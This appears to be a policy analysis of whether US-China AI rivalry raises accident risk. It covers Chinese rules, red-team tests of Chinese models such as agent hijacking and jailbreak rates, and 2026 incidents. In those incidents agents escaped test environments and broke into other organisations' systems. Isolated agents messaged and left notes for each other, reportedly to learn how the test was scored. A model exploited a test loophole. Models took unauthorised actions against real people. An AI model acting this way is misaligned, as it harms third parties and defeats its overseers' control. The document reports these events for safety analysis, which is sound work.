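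Rival governments also tend to fund protection against enemies rather than against mistakes. In September 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills to protect genetic data and biotechnology facilities from "malicious actors" (Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026)). Better computer security could prevent some accidents, such as by stopping faulty commands from reaching laboratory machines, but it would not stop a researcher from carrying home an infection from a sample wrongly labelled as dead.

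Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic had a natural or human cause. A government could justify that spending by pointing to a hostile rival, and the spending would be just as useful if an accident in one of the government's own laboratories started the outbreak.

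## China's AI safety rules and what its developers do

The claim that an AI accident is most likely in China assumes that people there pay too little attention to the risks. That could be true of the government, which makes the rules, or of the companies, which build and test the models. The argument that the government pays too little attention has become weaker since 2023. There is a stronger argument that the companies do, although much of it comes from a single American report.

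### From political content to severe risk

China's first AI rules dealt with online content. By late 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, had issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that required companies to evaluate the safety of their algorithms. As Sheehan (2024) explains in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, the evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed people's economic or social rights. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who demands AI *anquan* may mean keeping models under human control, protecting servers from hackers or censoring opinions.

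Chinese scientists raised severe risks from AI before politicians did. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI that improved itself until it far surpassed people would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Gao has also led a study session on AI for China's Politburo. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that unchecked AI could cause large-scale loss of life. They wanted big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Kelley's remark in 2023 that few people in China spoke publicly about the dangers of AI was therefore soon out of date, at least for senior scientists.

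In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a plan for economic and social policy that they draw up every five years. Sheehan notes that this call comes after passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while AI-generated content appears in a separate section. The leaders therefore probably had large threats to public safety in mind, though later official commentaries were inconsistent about which ones.

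Sheehan adds that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. Chinese policy advisers like to repeat a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A government that reasons this way has a motive to keep its safety rules light, and rivalry strengthens it.

### A safety institute that does not test models

In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside an international AI summit in Paris. They describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it was a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job was to represent China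 abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself.

Some of the association's members test models for answers that the government thinks would harm China's image, and for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The association's leaders claim government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship with the state is also unclear.

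According to Singer and colleagues, this arrangement lets China take part in international discussions without imposing binding requirements that could make its developers less competitive. This is some evidence that competition has kept Chinese rules weaker than they might have been. But the government also wants AI to revive economic growth at home, so it might have avoided strict requirements even without a foreign rival.

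### What is binding and what is advice

The most detailed Chinese document on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has published in three versions. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the committee wrote the first version to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Sheehan and Singer, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), saw growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that the second version did not rule out that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free of human control. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator (Xinhua, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released*, 2026).

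TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. The committee also sees signs that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether people will be able to predict and control the result. American researchers who worry about AI express similar concerns.

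An appendix gives advice on AI agents, which OhmyNews' *China's Chilling Warning on AI Risk*, a South Korean analysis, compares to personnel management. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. These precautions would help against accidents as well as attacks and resemble the FSB's advice to banks.

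But the committee also calls innovation the "first priority", and its idea of a safety risk is very broad. OhmyNews points out that its list of risks includes foreign export controls that interrupt supplies and threats to the state's ideology. A shortage of American chips may be a serious problem for a Chinese company, but it isn't a safety risk in the sense relevant to accidents.

Companies do not have to follow the framework. In a Chinese state television interview, *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators could use to judge companies. That may give it more weight than voluntary advice usually has, because Chinese companies have little room to resist their regulators.

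| Measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Political and other content |
| Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, 2025 | Binding | Attacks and failures in networks |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Agents that act improperly |
| National standard for the safety of AI agents | Mandatory once adopted; still a draft | Agents |
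| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Advice | All AI risks, including loss of control |

China therefore has binding rules for AI, but the strongest warnings about severe accidents are in a document that companies are free to ignore. The standard for agents could change that. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* quotes Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, as saying the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. The policy of May 2026 already directs developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions.

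Safety rules need people who can check compliance. In CNR's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

### What developers publish

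Sheehan (2024) found that universities produced most Chinese research on the safety of frontier models and companies produced relatively little, unlike in the United States. One company, Zhipu, signed an international pledge in May 2024 to put safeguards on its models. In *Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report, Remler alleged that several Chinese developers had made such promises and done very little to keep them.

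Remler's best evidence is about disclosure. American developers usually describe their safety tests in a "model card", a document they publish with a new model. Remler found that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentioned tests for biological dangers, although Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu also wrote little about security testing. A company may test a model and keep the results private, but customers and foreign governments can't rely on unreported tests.

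Chinese companies have also shown signs of haste. In March 2026 OpenClaw, free software that turns a model into an agent, became very popular in China, and Remler writes that every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days. That left little time to find out what the agents would do wrong. But the companies were competing with each other for Chinese users. Thorbecke writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, so its developers would be under pressure even if American AI did not exist.

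National rivalry may affect their safety testing less directly, by limiting their supply of chips. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and Zhipu says it is pushing every chip to its limit just to serve its users. A company in that position has fewer chips to spare for safety tests. Remler reports the shortage but does not say that it reduced testing, so this is an inference. If it is correct, export controls meant to keep China behind may also make Chinese models less safe.

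### What outside tests found

Remler reports several tests in which Chinese models did much worse than American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, tried to hijack agents by giving them malicious instructions, such as to send fraudulent emails or download malware. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on American models. Remler gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. Those rates could be 60% and 5%, or they could be 6% and 0.5%, which would be a much smaller problem in practice.

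He does give both rates for another test, in which testers tried to slip harmful commands past the model. Nearly 77% of attempts worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27% on OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 also refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as two American models.

A developer can easily lose a safeguard when it changes models. Researchers asked successive models harmful questions about biology and counted refusals. When Tencent and ByteDance switched to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. Refusals later rose again. Remler thinks that developers repaired the fault only because public tests had exposed it, and that they add safety measures separately to each new model instead of carrying them forward. The pattern fits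 that explanation, but developers could also have noticed the fault themselves.

If Remler is right, publicity improved safety even under China's political system. The episode also contradicts his statement that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, since by his own account Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful questions about biology.

These comparisons have three other weaknesses as evidence about accidents. Many of them involve DeepSeek, one company among several, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. They also test how well a model resists deliberate misuse, and a model that refuses every dangerous question could still delete a hospital's records by mistake. The tests are useful mainly as a sign of how much work a developer puts into safety in general.

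The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a topic the Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The effect seems accidental and may come from training the model to follow the party's line. If so, a rule about political content made ordinary software less safe. A programmer who asked for a harmless database could receive insecure code without knowing why.

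*Red Lines* is mainly about other matters, such as espionage, censorship, propaganda and military uses of AI. Remler sets aside dangers that any country's AI might pose, such as uncontrolled behaviour, except where weak safeguards make them worse. He also describes China's AI rules as a tool of political control rather than safety. That description fits the content rules but not the recent work on agents, which deals with non-political faults. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Tse says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently.

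American companies have been careless with Chinese models too. Remler reports that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider to claim it had rigorously tested a Chinese model before offering it to customers. Amazon and Google had never publicly claimed to have tested one. By June 2026, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late.

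### Whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to be dangerous

Eric Xu, one of the rotating chairmen of the technology company Huawei, offered another explanation for China's calmer debate. Thorbecke reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

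The remark can be read to mean that Chinese developers are inexperienced rather than reckless. A weak model cannot break out of a secure test environment, so its developer has never had to deal with one that did. On this reading, Chinese developers will become more careful once their own models start to misbehave. The remark can also be read as advice to accelerate towards a known danger. Thorbecke reads it roughly this way, and calls speeding up the wrong answer for both countries. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would also profit if Chinese developers built larger models.

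The first reading is probably closer to what Xu meant, but it doesn't justify speeding up. Developers can learn from other people's accidents, as Chinese officials already have. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Chinese models may also be closer to this stage than Xu suggested. The American company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment, and DeepSeek warned in a recent paper that agents can be "untrustworthy".

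Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary by skill and by source. Thorbecke suggests that Chinese models may be "just months behind", but this is not a measurement. Early in 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 65% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was wider in hacking. Remler judged that leading Chinese models could handle simple security tests but needed human help with complicated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level professional's work by itself. He expected Chinese models to reach that level during 2026.

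The gap in hacking ability between American and Chinese models may be smaller than it looks in Remler's chart. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested their own models with their own agent software. The Chinese scores come from outside testers such as Concordia AI, which used a standard set-up and allowed 30 interactions. Remler notes that better software raises a model's score on the same tasks. His chart also omits several newer Chinese models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

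Observers also disagree about whether China is catching up. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, estimates that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing power if it exported no advanced chips. Chinese developers can partly make up for a lack of computing power by training their models on the answers of better American models.

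### Why a lag helps and open release can hurt

The lag of Chinese models behind American ones lowers the risk from new abilities. If American models are the first to gain a dangerous skill, their developers will usually be the first to see it go wrong, and everyone else will have some time to prepare. If a Chinese model matched Mythos nine months after Mythos was released, banks would have nine months to repair flaws in their software before a second model could be used to exploit them. But the delay helps only if banks use it and the American developers report what they find.

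Many Chinese developers then release their models with open weights. After releasing a model this way, a developer cannot recall faulty copies, watch how people use them or block dangerous requests, and users can remove the model's safeguards cheaply. Remler concedes that American open-weight models share this weakness, but he thinks it matters more when the original safeguards are poor.

Open release also lets many organisations with different levels of skill run the same model. If 500 of them use it, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 39%. Most of those accidents would probably be small. But a downloaded copy does not change until its owner replaces it, so a bad update from the developer cannot break every copy on the same day, as it can when everyone uses the model through one supplier.

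Outsiders can also examine open-weight models. CAISI ran some of its tests on copies installed on its own machines, without needing the Chinese developers' permission. Outside testing partly makes up for the companies' silence about their own, if it is done soon after a release.

Chinese models are used abroad, so an accident caused by Chinese carelessness could happen in another country. Cursor and Windsurf, programming tools used by tens of thousands of engineers in Silicon Valley, have included models from the Chinese developer Zhipu. If code from one of these models brought down an American payment system, Zhipu would share responsibility with the American company that chose the model and installed its code. A count of accidents by country would not show that shared responsibility.

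### Whether anyone would report an accident

China has had deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents since 1 November 2025. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* explains that operators of critical infrastructure must tell the authorities within one hour, central government departments within two hours and most other network operators within four. If companies or managers conceal, falsify or delay a report and serious consequences follow, they face heavier penalties.

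These rules make the kind of cover-up that Drexel and Kelley describe riskier for the people involved, but they leave gaps. They cover cybersecurity incidents, which would probably include an AI agent damaging a network, but it is less clear that they would include a model behaving strangely in a laboratory. The heavier penalties apply only when an incident has serious consequences, so a company has less to fear from hiding a near miss, even though near misses are the least harmful warnings a developer can get.

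The reports also go to the authorities, not to the public or to other developers. The Soviet authorities knew about the 1975 reactor accident in Leningrad, but the operators at Chernobyl never learned its real cause. Tang Ning, a council member of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance, told state television that industry bodies should pass incident notices on to users and security companies. Without such notices, other companies may repeat the mistake and cause a second accident.

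Foreign governments would depend on Beijing to tell them about an AI accident in China. Zhang Hongjiang, an AI expert and visiting professor at Tsinghua, welcomed the American proposal for a US-China channel for reporting incidents. But he said in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI Loss-of-Control Risks Emerge* that people were still working out how serious an accident must be before one country notifies another.

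The small number of known Chinese AI accidents is weak evidence that few have happened. American companies have published embarrassing accounts of their own models' behaviour, which makes American AI look more accident-prone. Kimi K3's loophole, by contrast, became known through a foreign company.

### The Chinese argument about American rhetoric

Many Chinese commentators see Washington as the source of the danger. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Xin Qiang of Fudan University makes the rivalry version of the claim. He argues that American politicians fear China will catch up if they slow down or regulate, so they focus on containing China while safety and long-term risks are "in danger of being pushed aside".

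Chen supports this claim with recent American statements. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said Congress would not lead the effort to regulate AI safety and stressed that the country must not lose its edge over China. Both men also mentioned guardrails. Their statements show that rivalry is a common argument against stricter rules, which is a reason to take Xin seriously even though he was speaking to a state newspaper, but they aren't evidence that any company skipped a test.

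Chinese officials use much the same reasoning. An American opponent of regulation could also use the saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and President Xi Jinping has called technology "the main arena of international competition". In September 2026 China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger his country's critical infrastructure, the same fear that CNAS expresses about Chinese models.

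Chinese suspicion of American motives can also make caution harder, because Beijing has less reason to show restraint if it treats every American call for it as a trick. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development that month, a China Daily editorial dismissed the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China.

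The government's tone was less consistent than the editorial's. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day he called on countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI would not get out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

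## American AI policy, incidents and pauses in 2026

American companies build the most capable models, so if rivalry makes the front-runner careless, the evidence should be in the United States. American politicians often cite China when they argue against regulating AI. It is harder to show that developers take less care as a result, and two of the largest developers paused some of their training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

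### China as a reason against rules

President Trump began removing federal AI rules in his first week in office. His executive order of 23 January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies had to review their actions under the previous administration's order on safe AI, and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with this policy. The order does not mention China, but it does object to "ideological bias" in AI systems. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, has the main title *Winning the Race*.

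The clearest case of the China argument affecting a decision came on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an AI order a few hours before the ceremony. The order would, among other things, have let the government examine powerful models before release if their developers agreed. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump said, adding that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

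The claim about rivalry needs evidence of this kind, in which an official delayed a safety measure on a known date and gave the foreign competitor as his reason. This evidence is limited, however, because the argument about China may not fully explain the delay. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the reason was not entirely clear, and that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump then signed an order nearly identical to the draft on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), so the argument about China delayed a voluntary check by 12 days at most.

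In September, Trump used the same argument against a general slowdown. In Ireland on the 13th, he said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). He said guardrails were possible, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he thought winning would itself help deal with the risks.

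The same month, Trump telephoned a conference in Los Angeles and called the fear of an AI takeover "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. These remarks suggest a motive other than competition with China, because a president who believes the danger is imaginary would oppose strict rules even if China had no AI industry.

His tone changed in November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. The election probably explains the change better than the race does, since China was as strong a competitor as it had been in September. In the same interview he said that China "has no guardrails", which is wrong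 because some of China's AI rules are binding.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI. In the same sentence he rejected "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, or "globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). If he said "globalist", he was mainly rejecting international rules, which would be easier to reconcile with the interview.

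### Federal reviews and state laws

The United States still has some federal safety checks. Under the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. The order also set up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to find software flaws and coordinate patches, and told officials to help community banks, among others, get better defensive tools. But it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

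Older arrangements also continued. OpenAI noted in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that frontier developers already worked with CAISI. The government tightened its rules on high-risk biological research and DNA orders that year, so rivalry with China did not prevent new safety rules in at least one field.

The White House settled the details of the model reviews with leading companies in early August and decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the scheme covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street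 Institute worried instead that officials were creating a licensing system in private.

The scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models, including, as Nolan notes, the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Including them would change little as long as participation is voluntary, because a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight developers, who might have taken part.

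The timing of the reviews is a bigger weakness. The government reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, which would be too late to prevent an accident during development. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing.

Several states went further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. In December 2025, the president had issued an order to discourage state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft that would temporarily override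 some state laws.

California passed its laws even though OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, so fear of losing to China does not always stop a government from imposing binding rules. But state legislators are not responsible for national defence, so they may feel that fear less than a president does.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which could help outsiders judge the company's work.

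This is a documented case of a developer making a precaution depend on its lead. In the basic race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety also increases with its lead. A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead. However, if every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause when they were level, which is when the basic model predicts the greatest danger.

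The condition applies to any competitor, foreign or domestic. If all Chinese developers left the market, Anthropic would still compete closely with OpenAI and Google, so it would often lack a significant lead. If its American competitors left instead, Anthropic would lead Chinese developers by several months, which may or may not count as significant. Domestic rivalry is therefore enough to explain the new condition, and Chinese competition may have added little.

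A company can also do more than it has promised in writing. Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, although the new policy might not have required it to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, so it was an accident, although it would have been a crime if a person had done it.

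Other organisations soon reported incidents too. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and it had reported four incidents by late September, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August, according to Nolan. She also reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours and did not regard them as separate incidents.

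| Who ran the model | What happened | Reported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | They were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring worked |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Models entered three organisations' systems | Wrongly configured tests |
| A testing company working with Meta, disclosed in August | A Meta model entered another company's systems and changed them | The testing company's configuration error |
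| AI Security Institute, July | Models acted against real people and organisations | Not fully understood |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | A configuration error |

None of these explanations involves haste or foreign competition, but that is only weak evidence that neither played a part. METR studied the agents' behavior, not their developers' deadlines, and a company investigating itself has little reason to report that it was in a hurry. A configuration error can also have a deeper cause, such as the lack of a second check at Knight Capital.

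OpenAI's account suggests that the company missed an early warning. Two of its security researchers traced the behaviour back to early May, about two months before the attack, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for each other. More thorough monitoring might have found the notes, but to blame competition, an investigator would have to show that OpenAI had cut its monitoring, or put off improving it, to go faster.

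The British incidents are a useful comparison because the institute had no product to launch. It had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. These incidents suggest that very capable agents can cause such accidents even when the tester is under no commercial pressure. Competition may still have affected how soon such agents existed and how many organisations were testing them.

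Unlike the Uber crash, these failures could spread from one organisation to another. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that in one of Anthropic's incidents, harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The known harm was limited, but an agent that altered files on Hugging Face could have affected many of the developers around the world who download them.

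### The pauses

OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. One part of its training, for models it planned to release, stopped for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that type did not start until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

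In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after the research model gained internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

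These decisions are good evidence that competition leaves developers some room to be careful. Shelving a finished model is especially costly because the company loses sales while its competitors keep selling. But the pauses came after accidents, when the companies also had to consider their reputations, possible lawsuits and new laws.

The pauses were also short compared with the American lead. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which would be about a seventh of the lead if Chinese developers were six months behind. The company could stop for that long without much risk that a Chinese competitor would overtake it, so we can infer little from its behaviour in 2026 about what it would do if one were only three weeks behind.

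The September pause was useful. OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many popular web programs. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version at the time. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

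If 11 days of concentrated work can uncover such flaws, OpenAI probably spent too little time looking for them before. This is the best sign in the episode that OpenAI took too little care, but it doesn't show whether the reason was competition with China, competition with Anthropic and Google, or simply that nobody expected agents to behave this way.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments to cooperate internationally. The next day the president rejected calls to slow AI (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Amodei.

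Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Neither company committed to slowing down on its own. This is what one would expect in a race, since outside evaluation delays a company much less than a deliberate slowdown would.

The proposal for companies to coordinate also suggests that much of the pressure on American developers to hurry comes from each other. If they were hurrying only because of China, an agreement among themselves would slow them all down and leave Chinese companies free to catch up. China still sets a limit in Amodei's plan, since he did not want democracies to lose their lead.

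National rivalry matters more to President Trump's answer. Only the federal government could slow all American developers at once, and Trump gave the lead over China as a reason not to. National rivalry may therefore be working through commercial rivalry, but the size of the effect is unclear because Trump also doubted the danger and might have refused anyway.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism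 and police yourselves."

Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

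The Accord's controls have to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This second requirement directly addresses the summer's accidents. The Accord also applies during training, so it could catch problems that the August reviews would find too late.

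But the Accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could therefore hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and both could say they had complied. The Accord's text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but does not commit anyone to doing so.

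The Accord also does not limit how fast companies advance, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race. It does not cover customers such as banks, which can still give a thoroughly tested agent access to too many accounts. Chinese developers and smaller American ones did not sign.

Even so, an agreement of this type could reduce the pressure to skip checks, because when six competitors accept the same duties at the same time, none falls behind the others by complying. This works only if each can see that the others are complying too, which is difficult if they use different auditors and keep the results private.

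In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and to announce by then how they would monitor their models. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. In early December the outside audits, which would be the hardest part of the Accord for a hurried company to fake, had been promised but not carried out.

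## Agreement with the rival or a larger lead

The White House Accord does not cover Chinese developers, so it does not address the reason Trump gave for refusing a general slowdown. If rivalry is the main danger, the remedy is an agreement with China. CNAS, which worries more about China neglecting safety, wants a larger American lead instead. The United States could widen its lead by developing AI faster or by denying China advanced chips.

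Within one week in November 2026, the United States tried both to widen its AI lead over China and to reach an agreement with it. On the 16th, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On the 19th, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

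### The incident channel and the dialogue

The talks date from Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports much the same account from the White House, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

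The Chinese and American governments disagreed about when their AI dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

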